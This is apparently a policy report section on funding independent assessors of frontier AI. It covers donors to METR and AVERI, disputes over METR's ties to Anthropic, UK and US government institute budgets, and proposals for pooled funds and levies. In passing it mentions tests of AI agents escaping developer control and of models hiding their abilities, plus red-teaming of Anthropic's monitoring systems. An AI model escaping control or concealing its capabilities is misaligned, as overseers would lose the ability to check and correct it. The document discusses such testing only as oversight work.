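Barring donations from executives mainly addresses the danger that a company will pay its assessor indirectly. An executive can influence who gets access to a model, which makes a personal donation hard to separate from the company's interests. An ordinary engineer has much less of this influence but may own more shares than an executive who joined recently. METR's ban on donations from any current employee covers both cases. AVERI could reduce the risk from employees' shareholdings without a complete ban by limiting the size of employees'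 gifts or refusing gifts from those with large holdings.

AVERI accepts free model use from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to MINT Research. With six suppliers, it would be less affected by losing one than an assessor with a single supplier would, unless it wanted to test that company's own models. On funding, Brundage is most confident that assessors should adopt an explicit policy, because without one they may drift towards relying on the companies they audit and accepting weak standards.

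### What donors may want

Donors rarely have a product whose launch depends on a favourable report, so they are more likely to influence which questions an assessor studies than what it concludes. A grant for a named project lets the donor choose the subject, while an unrestricted grant leaves the choice to the assessor. METR receives gifts through the donation platform Every.org in unrestricted batches, so those donors have little control over its work. A foundation that can offer several million dollars has more influence, even if it attaches no conditions, because METR will want to apply again.

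Some of METR's funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. Many of its followers worry that AI could cause a global catastrophe. METR's focus on whether people could lose control of AI systems suits these donors, while someone who cared more about discrimination in hiring would fund different tests. Donors who worry about catastrophe may also be quicker to fund more research after an alarming result than after a reassuring one.

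METR's published work is not consistently alarming. In a randomised trial, it found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, which gives little support to the idea that AI is about to transform research. It has also published notes on how far its time-horizon estimates depend on modelling assumptions. These publications don't rule out donor influence on which projects METR chooses, but an organisation trying to exaggerate AI progress would have reason to avoid publishing them.

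The AI Underwriting Company, a donor, has a commercial interest in assessments becoming more common. Insurers need reliable information to set prices, and audits could supply it. Brundage expects insurers to require independent evaluations before they cover businesses that depend heavily on AI, which would create work for the kind of auditors AVERI promotes. The company has good reason to want accurate information for its own use, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. It also has a weaker reason to welcome public exaggeration, since customers may buy more policies if they believe the risk is high.

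A foundation may also depend on AI companies through its investments. Large foundations usually invest in many companies, and most broad portfolios now contain shares in Google, Microsoft or Amazon. A rule that barred donors with any investment in AI would therefore exclude nearly every large foundation. A threshold would be more practical, such as requiring disclosure when a donor supplies more than 5% of an assessor's budget and holds more than 5% of its own assets in one frontier developer.

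### The dispute over METR's ties to Anthropic

When Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, he gave METR as an example. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics then questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reported. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That reply addresses direct payment but not donors' investments or personal relationships.

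The most widely read version of the investment argument came from Kevin Bass, a Substack writer whose post on X drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos. He claimed that Anthropic shares owned by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund the Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving, and that these in turn support METR. Protos said it had not checked the claim.

Forbes, as cited by Protos, reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes later put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion. Moskovitz has confirmed that the shares exist, saying they were "entirely in our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit.

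It is less clear which organisation holds the shares. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said that they had not literally gone to his organisation, which is legally separate from Good Ventures. The latest available tax filing for Good Ventures lists $10.1 billion in assets but groups private investments into general categories without naming Anthropic, so it neither confirms nor rules out a stake.

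The evidence is weakest for the claim that this money reaches METR. METR's website does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving as donors, but this does not rule them out, because the list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds without naming their contributors. In 2022, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. Past grants to a parent organisation are much weaker evidence of dependence than current funding would be.

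The connection is much easier to establish for Epoch AI. It lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, which brings the grants it records from that donor since March 2025 to about $34.6 million. Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic and is Dario Amodei's sister. This doesn't show that anyone has influenced Epoch AI's results, but readers can see who paid and how much.

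If a donor to METR owned a large stake in Anthropic, it could lose a lot of money from a critical report. A 1% fall in the value of a $7.7 billion holding would cost $77 million, more than all the commitments METR announced in August. Moskovitz has said he doesn't benefit personally, but his foundation would still have less to give away.

That loss would affect METR's work only if the donor blamed METR for the fall and was willing to punish it by withholding grants, and if METR expected this and needed the money enough to soften its report. By contrast, a company that pays its assessor directly can hire a different one. The size of the risk also depends on the donor's share of the budget. Suppose a critical report makes a payer 20 percentage points less likely to renew. An assessor with a $20 million budget would lose an expected $3.2 million a year if that payer supplied 80% of its money,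 but $400,000 if it supplied 10%.

Bass's argument also makes METR's reports hard to use as evidence. He claims that alarming media stories about AI raise Anthropic's value and that METR's reviews of the company are suspiciously positive. If he is right, both alarming and reassuring findings could serve Anthropic. It is more useful to check whether METR publishes specific faults that Anthropic would have to correct. In March 2026, METR disclosed that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. This disclosure is good evidence that METR can report bad news about Anthropic, but it doesn't show what METR may have left out. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the key findings in METR's later report on how much AI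 is speeding up the company's research.

METR's personal and professional ties to developers are better documented. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also said it was working from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosted some developers' staff. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

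Changing donors would not remove these ties. In a field of a few hundred specialists, barring everyone with a friend at a developer might leave few qualified people, but METR could avoid assigning staff to assess companies where they have close relationships. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the remaining ones in its reports. To judge a particular report, readers would need to know whether the conflicts involve the people who wrote it.

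### How long donors can keep paying

Donors can stop giving for reasons unrelated to the quality of an assessor's work. A foundation may get a new director, move its money to another cause, or decide that AI developers should pay. If a donor that supplies 40% of a $20 million annual budget does not renew, the assessor must replace $8 million a year or cut staff. Similar organisations may be asking the same few foundations for money. Ralston gives to both METR and AVERI, and the study of system cards described earlier found more overlap among funders than chance would produce.

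METR's long list of donors offers some protection against losing any one of them, particularly if none provides a large share of its funding. Epoch AI relies much more on Coefficient Giving, so it is more vulnerable if that funder changes its mind. But a long list helps less if the donors' wealth rises and falls together. Several donors might hold technology shares, and a collapse in AI valuations could reduce their giving all at once. Developers short of money might cut their own safety spending at the same time, when outside checks would be especially useful.

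Recurring assessments may also appeal less to donors than new research. METR says that independent funding has allowed it to pursue "the most promising research directions". A donor who pays for a new way of measuring AI can see a clear result, while the fifth review of the same company's safeguards may find nothing new. That review still matters because the company may have changed its models or weakened a safeguard since the fourth. Multi-year, unrestricted grants suit this work better than project grants because the assessor doesn't have to present each routine review as new research.

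Placing one assessment team at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would cost roughly $18 million a year, assuming teams of six at $500,000 per person. METR's $71 million would cover this for almost four years if it did nothing else. If each company had three assessors, each with its own team, so that they could check one another, the annual cost would rise to $54 million and the money would last about 16 months. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, so it might not be able to spend the money quickly.

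Donors can afford to fund assessments of several developers for a few years, and their funding has already produced work that would be harder to organise through separate contracts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot published in 2026, examined the risk of AI agents escaping their developers' control, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. When no developer pays, none can buy a more generous comparison with its competitors. But donors cannot make a company take part.

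It is also questionable whether donors should pay for assessments that the developers could easily afford. Three million dollars a year is about 0.0003% of Anthropic's valuation in May 2026, while a foundation could spend the same sum on causes that have no wealthy company to fund them. When AVERI tested Gemini without charge, its donors helped to pay for a confidential report to Google. That made sense for a pilot, but a permanent arrangement would give some of the world's richest companies free safety testing.

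## Assessment paid for by governments

Governments can pay for assessment out of taxes, so the assessor needs neither a developer's fee nor a foundation's grant. In Britain and the United States, government institutes test models with their own staff. Public bodies can also hire private assessors or fund programmes that help new assessors and methods get started.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares these options for designing new tests. State institutes can be independent of developers and use classified information, but they are expensive and do little to help private assessors grow. Joint work with contractors adds specialist skills but takes more coordination. Grants give researchers more freedom to experiment and to repeat each other's work, but give the government less control over quality.

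### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research spending plans, DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for the financial year ending in March 2026 and £60 million for each of the following four years. It described the £60 million as enough to maintain current operations. With annual inflation at 2%, the last £60 million budget would buy about 6% less than the first £60 million budget.

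The government has since promised the institute an additional £120 million to test new AI systems and develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The October announcement gives no period for the spending. The money would raise the annual budget by two-thirds, to £100 million, if spread over three years, or by a third if spread over six.

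In its July 2026 annual report, DSIT (2026) said the institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. A budget of £60 million is about £600,000 for each of 100 technical staff, but it also has to cover computing and the policy, strategy and operations staff, who are not included in that count.

Some of this spending helps private assessors too. The institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so a small non-profit doesn't have to build its own.

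### The American centre

The American institute has had three names but has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce's measurement laboratory. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. By October 2026, it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

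The US centre has much less money than the British institute. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's funding at $11.0 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The administration asked Congress to raise this to $28.0 million for the following year, but in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) still gave the allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's.

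Other published figures differ because they count different things. Congress allocated $10 million for 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the figure at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

The centre's staff numbers are harder to establish from official documents. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions and $56 million for all of NIST's AI work in 2026, of which the centre is only one part. The administration asked for 34 more positions in the same budget line.

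With the larger budget, NIST would have the centre test commercial AI systems for cybersecurity risks and for chemical and biological threats, study leading Chinese models, and track the general progress of AI. That is a lot of work for $28 million, which would pay for 56 people at $500,000 per assessor, the figure assumed earlier for donor-funded teams. The $11.0 million would pay for 22, too few to place a team of six at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord.

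Some members of Congress want to go further. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, sponsored a bill that would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. He told a hearing in July 2026 that it would eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He had offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer also cites a procedural rule that kept the bill below a $20 million spending ceiling.

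### Buying work from private assessors

The European AI Office buys some of the expertise it needs to enforce EU rules. In July 2025 it invited bids for six contracts for technical help with AI safety, worth up to about €9 million in total. Five covered risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and wider harm to society. The sixth was for software to test AI agents. The average of €1.5 million per contract would pay for about three assessors for a year at the rate assumed above.

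The private assessors the Office pays include METR, which supports its approach and technical methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR doesn't publish the value of the contract. Because the client is a regulator that wants to know how to judge models, METR doesn't have to please a developer to get the contract renewed.

METR helps the Office decide how to assess loss of control, and it also has staff working inside Anthropic, whose models the Office regulates. METR's inside knowledge should improve its advice, but a method it helped design may also have its blind spots, which the Office would need other advisers to notice.

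In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute tried a different division of labour with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. The institute and Scale's research laboratory would design tests together, and Scale would run them. Developers of any size could volunteer a model, have it tested once, and choose to share the results with AI safety institutes around the world. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, which would be slow and expensive.

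Scale did not say in its announcement who would pay for the tests. It described developers coming to Scale for testing and governments avoiding the cost of doing it themselves, which suggests that developers would pay. If so, the tests would have been publicly designed but paid for by developers. A developer could not have chosen easier questions within the scheme, but it could have stayed out or kept a bad score private.

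Both partners changed within months. In June 2025, the government renamed the institute and gave it a greater emphasis on innovation. The same month, Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive. This gave Meta's competitors good reason to hesitate before giving Scale an unreleased model. Meta's stake would also make it hard for Scale to meet the AI Evaluator Forum's later condition that frontier developers must not own an embedded assessor. It is unclear whether any developer used the scheme.

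### Building an assurance industry

The British government also supports private companies that check AI systems of all kinds, including recruitment software and medical tools. It calls this work AI assurance. In November 2024, DSIT estimated that 524 companies in Britain supplied AI assurance, employed about 12,600 people and added £1.01 billion a year to the economy. These estimates draw on an economic analysis, an industry survey and interviews.

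These numbers cover a much broader industry than frontier AI assessment. Only 84 of the 524 companies specialised in AI assurance. The others sold it alongside other products or services, so the totals depend heavily on how much of their business the researchers attributed to assurance. A large assurance industry could supply experienced auditors for frontier assessment, but someone who can check a recruitment tool for bias may not know how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities.

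DSIT also projected that the industry could add more than £6.5 billion a year by 2035, which would require growth of about 18% a year for 11 years. That growth would depend heavily on whether customers or laws required companies to buy assurance, which was uncertain in 2024.

In September 2025, the UK government announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new assurance methods. The fund is about 1% of what DSIT estimated the industry adds to the economy in a year. It could pay for useful prototypes, but companies that develop better tests will still need customers for them.

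The AI Security Institute has a separate £5 million Challenge Fund for outside researchers. According to DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, it offers up to £200,000 per project, enough for at least 25 projects. Researchers can study, for example, how to prevent misuse or keep AI systems under human control. Again, the money pays for research that assessors may later use, not for assessing a particular model.

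The government can increase demand further by becoming a customer. In October 2026, HM Treasury added £60 million to a scheme through which the state buys new technology. Its subjects include AI security and assurance, health, and social care, but the announcement doesn't break down the money by subject.

### What public money can do

Taxes spread the cost of a published assessment across the businesses and citizens who benefit from it, so none of them can leave the others to pay. A state institute also doesn't lose a fee when a developer dislikes its report.

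Security clearances give government assessment another advantage. A realistic test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon may depend on what governments know about existing weapons. Thurnherr and colleagues say that large-scale work with classified material is difficult for private organisations, and impossible with the most sensitive material in some areas. UK AISI has close links to people who handle such information. It lists Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, as its interim director.

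But much of the work does not need classified material. Thurnherr and colleagues note, for example, that assessors can test whether a model helps someone plan and troubleshoot biology experiments without revealing anything sensitive. The case for state testing is strongest where secret knowledge would change the result, and weaker for measuring how well a model writes software, which METR and other private assessors already do.

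The British institute's results suggest that money and staff matter in practice. In July 2026, Transformer reported that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The comparison is imperfect because the American centre may have reported faults privately. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for AI assessment, but the vulnerabilities are listed in the developers' own documents.

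### Pay, budgets and voluntary access

State institutes and AI developers recruit from the same small group of specialists. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the July hearing that these experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to attract them for temporary "tours of duty". Anthropic alone had operating expenses of more than $12 billion in 2025, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. The British institute's planned £60 million a year (about $80 million) is less than 1% of that.

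Temporary appointments bring in current knowledge but create the conflicts of interest that cooling-off periods are meant to prevent. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led a governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their experience probably makes the institute better at testing those companies' models. A ban on hiring such people would protect the institute's independence but leave it considerably less skilled.

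Governments can be slow to give an assessor more money, and they can cut its budget quickly when they want to save. The American centre received $10 million in each of three successive years, although the models it tested changed greatly. Britain's four-year plan gives staff more security, but DSIT warned that the plan's figures were only a guide. DSIT (2026) explained in a later budget document that ministers could move unspent money between programmes during the year. An institute that hires more slowly than expected could therefore lose money it was counting on.

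Neither institute can require a developer to provide a model, so both depend on voluntary agreements, as private assessors do. But governments can influence developers in other ways. In 2026 the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Developers that expect such decisions have a reason to cooperate with an official assessor, even if no law requires it.

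But the same episode suggests that a government may pay for an assessment and still give it little weight. Transformer reports that the American centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but its findings seem to have had little effect on the decision. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders had more say.

### Independence from the government

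A state institute may take no fees from developers but still work for a government that wants them to succeed. Gates and Szakal said the purpose of expanding the American centre was to accelerate AI innovation, spread American AI around the world and achieve "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". A report that an American model is dangerous could work against all three aims, while a similar report on a Chinese model could help with them.

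The centre had already published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. Its conclusions may be accurate, but readers would have more reason to trust the centre if it also published equally detailed criticism of American models.

In 2026, the administration made that harder. Transformer describes three changes over three months:

- In April, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had worked at Anthropic, and reports attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards the company.
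- In May, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.
- In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials to let the centre resume publishing, according to his office. His letter highlighted the centre's work on Chinese models, so the ban also worried a politician who shared the administration's interest in American leadership. The centre had not resumed publishing by November.

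By then, the centre had also lost Burns's replacement. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three senior officials would move there and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

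ABC News notes that staff near the president may get more attention for their findings and more money for their work. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a test result. But as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot check whether its findings agree with what the government does.

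Britain has had no comparable dispute, though its government also has interests that could affect assessment. DSIT is responsible for both the institute and bringing AI investment to Britain. Leung is both the institute's chief technology officer and an adviser to the prime minister on AI. This gives the institute's findings a direct route to the prime minister but makes it harder to tell technical advice from political advice.

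The government also accepts help from companies whose models the institute tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered a new government laboratory for detecting biological threats up to £200 million in free model use, more than the £120 million that HM Treasury promised the institute in the same announcement. The laboratory is separate from the institute, and nothing indicates that the offer depends on favourable test results. But if a dispute over a critical report led the companies to withdraw the offer, the government would lose valuable support, even though the institute would not.

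A state institute also usually gets all its income from one government. A private assessor that relied on one client for all its income would exceed any reasonable cap on dependence. If an unwelcome finding made ministers 10 percentage points more likely to cut a £60 million budget by a quarter, it would cost the institute an expected £1.5 million a year. Levies on companies could provide separate income, but ministers could still apply pressure if they had the power to dismiss the director or block a report.

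Obernolte's bill would make the American centre harder to abolish. He argued in January that it was unhealthy for each new administration to create its own agency. The bill also provides for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST, perhaps to become a separate agency within the Commerce Department. A secure budget would help the centre recruit, but would not give it the right to publish. The law would need to grant that right expressly, for example by letting the government remove classified details but not withhold a whole report. Anthropic has accepted a similar limit on its control over METR's reports.

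Assessment by several governments offers another check. If the US government withheld a finding about an American model, the British institute might still discover and publish the same fault. The British and American institutes have agreed to share research and testing, which could help them confirm each other's results. But an institute that receives a finding in confidence may be unable to publish it, so each also needs to run some tests on its own.

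## Pooled funds and choosing the assessor separately from paying

A developer that hires its own assessor can stop paying it or choose a different one next time. Reform proposals try to remove one or both of these powers, through separate payment, where no developer's money goes directly to its assessor, separate selection, where someone other than the developer chooses the assessor, or both.

Paying for an assessment and choosing the assessor can be separated. Donors pay for METR's work at Anthropic, but Anthropic still decided to let METR in. When asked who had paid for AVERI's test of Gemini, Miles Brundage of AVERI raised pooled industry funding and also a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select" (MINT Research report), so somebody else would appoint the assessor.

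Brundage's rule addresses the assessor's fear of losing repeat business, because a dissatisfied developer would no longer decide who gets the next contract. The rule would need only a body to appoint assessors and a way to stop developers from disputing or delaying payment, not a pooled fund. A pooled fund that let each developer pick its own assessor would do less to protect independence, because the developer could still choose a lenient one.

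Separate selection also has to cover the individual assessors. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the teams that assess it. If an outside body appoints the organisation but the developer can reject its toughest investigator, the developer still has some control over who assesses it.

### Four proposals

In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed the most detailed plan for a pool. They modeled it on the TÜV, the German system of technical inspection. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, and that association grew into the first TÜV. Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to set up something similar, an AI Assessment Fund, before a disaster happens.

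Developers would supply most of the Assessment Fund's money, and donors could add to it. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and make the first payment, perhaps by expanding a research fund it already has. An independent non-profit would then run the Assessment Fund with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would select and pay the assessors, so developers would neither choose their assessors nor pay them directly.

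Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, also wants companies and governments to pool money for assessors. She told Jefferson Public Radio that AI assessment could otherwise repeat the mistakes of bond rating, where bond sellers shopped for the rating they wanted. In September 2026, she and Nicholas Garcia proposed a new federal clearinghouse in the federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. It would accredit private auditors and assign them to audits, and developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system.

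Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, but in its Advanced AI Framework (2026) it recommends that governments either fund evaluators themselves or arrange pooled funding. It also warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high. But its basic requirement is that each developer "engage" at least one qualified evaluator, so the developer chooses its evaluator unless the government adds random assignment.

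| Proposal | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Check on assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025 | Developers, through a fund; donors may add money | The fund | Entry criteria and approved methods |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Government or a pooled fund | The developer; random assignment possible | Government ratings, possibly licences |
| Brundage's rule, 2026 | The developer under assessment | Someone else | Left open |
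| Federation of American Scientists, September 2026 | Developers that opt in | Federal clearinghouse | Accreditation |

### Who contributes, and by what formula

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put this spending at $19 billion to $100 billion for the leading companies, so each would pay about $10 million to $50 million. They compare this to the average audit fee for an S&P 500 company. FERF's *Audit Fees Stable, But One-Third of Finance Leaders Are Questioning the Value* (2026) puts that average at $12.2 million, so the comparison holds only for the bottom of their range.

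Capital spending rises with the scale of AI development, so tying contributions to it would let the fund grow without new negotiations. But it is an awkward measure of who develops AI. A developer that rents computing power from a cloud company has little capital spending. The cloud company has a lot, but its data centres also serve many other customers, so contributors could argue for years about which ones count.

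Two existing levies use other formulas. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates American auditors, gets most of its money from an accounting support fee. The Board first works out how much it needs, and the SEC approves the total. The Board then divides most of the bill among public companies by market value:

*company's fee = total charged to companies × company's market value ÷ combined market value of all paying companies*.

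The calculation uses average market values over the previous year, exempts companies worth $75 million or less, and charges investment funds less. The SEC (2026) approved a total fee of $306.0 million for 2026, of which public companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers pay the rest. A company that made up 2% of the combined market value would owe about $5.6 million.

Under its Digital Services Act, the European Union charges online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU for the cost of supervising them. The European Commission estimates its costs for the year and divides them among these services according to their number of users. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year, so a company with a profit of €10 billion would pay at most €5 million, and one that made a loss would pay nothing.

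Meta complained that the cap exempts loss-making companies and leaves others to pay a disproportionate share. The same cap would work badly for AI, where a developer can have very large sales and still make a loss. Meta and TikTok also challenged their bills, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled them because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court kept the bills in force for a limited time while the Commission corrected this. Companies that owe millions will look for such mistakes, so a law creating an AI levy would need to settle the formula carefully.

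Both levies pay for regulators, not auditors. American public companies still pay their own accounting firms, and the Digital Services Act makes large platforms commission and pay for yearly audits, so neither system is a precedent for paying assessors from a pool. They show only that governments can collect money from an industry by formula without letting any one company decide how much its overseer gets.

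Auditing also costs far more than regulating auditors. The roughly 470 S&P 500 companies that FERF analysed paid an average of $12.2 million each in audit fees for the 2024 financial year, or about $5.7 billion in total. That is about 20 times what all public companies pay through the accounting support fee in 2026. If AI followed the same pattern, a levy large enough to fund a regulator would pay for only a small part of the assessments.

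### A 0.1% levy on two developers

Revenue may be the simplest basis for a levy on AI developers. The available figures are unaudited run rates, which project revenue from a short recent period over a full year. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's run rate had passed $40 billion, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

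| Developer | Reported run rate | Levy at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $40–70 billion | $40–70 million |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | $65 million |
| Total | $105–135 billion | $105–135 million |

At $500,000 per assessor, the levy would pay for 210 to 270 people. That is about twice the 108 needed to place three teams of six at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, though only two of those companies would pay the levy.

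A levy of 0.1% of revenue would be a small but noticeable expense for developers. FERF found that companies with revenue above $5 billion pay their auditors 0.057% of revenue, which would be about $37 million for a company of Anthropic's reported size. The levy would cost Anthropic $65 million on top of its ordinary audit fees.

The two estimates for OpenAI, published less than two months apart, imply levy incomes that differ by $30 million. A fund could not hire permanent staff with income that uncertain. Charging the levy on the previous year's audited revenue would make the amount predictable, though the fund's income would lag behind a fast-growing industry. The American method avoids the problem by fixing the budget first and using company data only to divide the bill.

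A revenue levy would also miss a company that trains a dangerous model before it sells much. The Anthropic framework avoids this problem by covering companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A levy could similarly be based on the larger of revenue and research spending.

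### When companies refuse to pay

A voluntary fund gives each developer a reason to let the others pay, and staying out may also spare it awkward findings. The opt-in fee in the Federation of American Scientists' plan has the same problem unless members get something that non-members can't, such as an accredited audit that customers require.

A company can also join a fund and then threaten to leave. If a fund charged OpenAI and Anthropic 0.1% of revenue, Anthropic would supply between 48% and 62% of the money, depending on which figure for OpenAI's revenue is right. If Anthropic withdrew after a critical report, the fund might have to dismiss half its assessors. Requiring each contributor to pay several years in advance would reduce the immediate effect of a withdrawal, and having more contributors would make the fund less dependent on any one of them.

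A compulsory levy largely removes this threat, because a company that dislikes a report still owes the money. It can also reach foreign companies if it applies to sales or users in a country, as the EU's fee does. But it requires legislation, and companies can lobby for a lower rate or challenge the levy in court. A voluntary fund could start sooner and serve as a trial while a legislature works on a levy, provided developers don't use the fund to argue against the levy.

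### Who holds the money

The Frontier Model Forum already runs a small pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in October 2023 with the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) announced more than $10 million in funding, with further contributions expected. As of August 2026, the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still described it as a "$10 million+" initiative.

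At first the Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, gave out the money. An advisory committee of outside experts, grant specialists and representatives of AI companies supported Meridian, according to Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund*. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing. The Forum, which is the developers' own industry body, now manages the fund directly, although the money is meant partly for independent evaluation. Koivula and Tlaie cited Meridian's role as a precedent for independent management a month after the announcement, when the arrangement was already ending.

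The fund has made two rounds of grants. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the second round drew over 100 proposals and gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients. The recipients included Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty, all of which later gained roles assessing OpenAI or Anthropic. The grants paid for research, such as SecureBio's tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. They did not pay anyone to decide whether a particular model was safe to release.

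The fund invited proposals for the second round in late 2024, while Meridian was still running it. The Forum announced the recipients in December 2025, though some may have received money earlier. A wait that long is usually acceptable for research but not for an assessment before a launch. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects aimed at urgent problems, so the AI Safety Fund is not currently becoming the larger fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed.

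A government body can also hold a pooled fund. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a research programme that combines money from several governments with contributions from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Cummings (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* that OpenAI committed about £5.6 million, equal to a fifth of the first round of grants. This arrangement makes an industry body less likely to take control of the money. But the institute also tests these companies' models, so a company annoyed by a test result could decline to contribute again.

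### Contributors who control the fund

Pooling funds does not help much if the contributors run the pool. For example, an assessor might have six developers as clients, each providing a sixth of its income. If a critical report makes the developer concerned 30 percentage points less likely to renew, the assessor loses 5% of its income on average. An assessor that gets all its income from a fund has the same expected loss if the offended developer can raise the chance that the fund drops it by just 5 percentage points.

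With *n* equal clients, let *D* be the fall in the chance that a criticised developer renews its own contract, and *d* the increase in the chance that a criticised developer gets the fund to drop the assessor. The pool protects the assessor better only if

*d < D/n*.

Any reduction in the developer's influence is an improvement for an assessor with only one client. But if an assessor already has many clients, a badly governed fund could make things worse by letting a single contributor threaten all its income.

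One remedy is to let developers advise the fund but not vote on appointments, renewals or findings. Bak-Coleman describes a similar rule in medicine, where the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let an expert with ties to a company join a panel's discussion of recommendations that affect it, but not vote on them. Koivula and Tlaie want the fund to consider industry's views, which would fit such a rule, but they don't specify who would vote.

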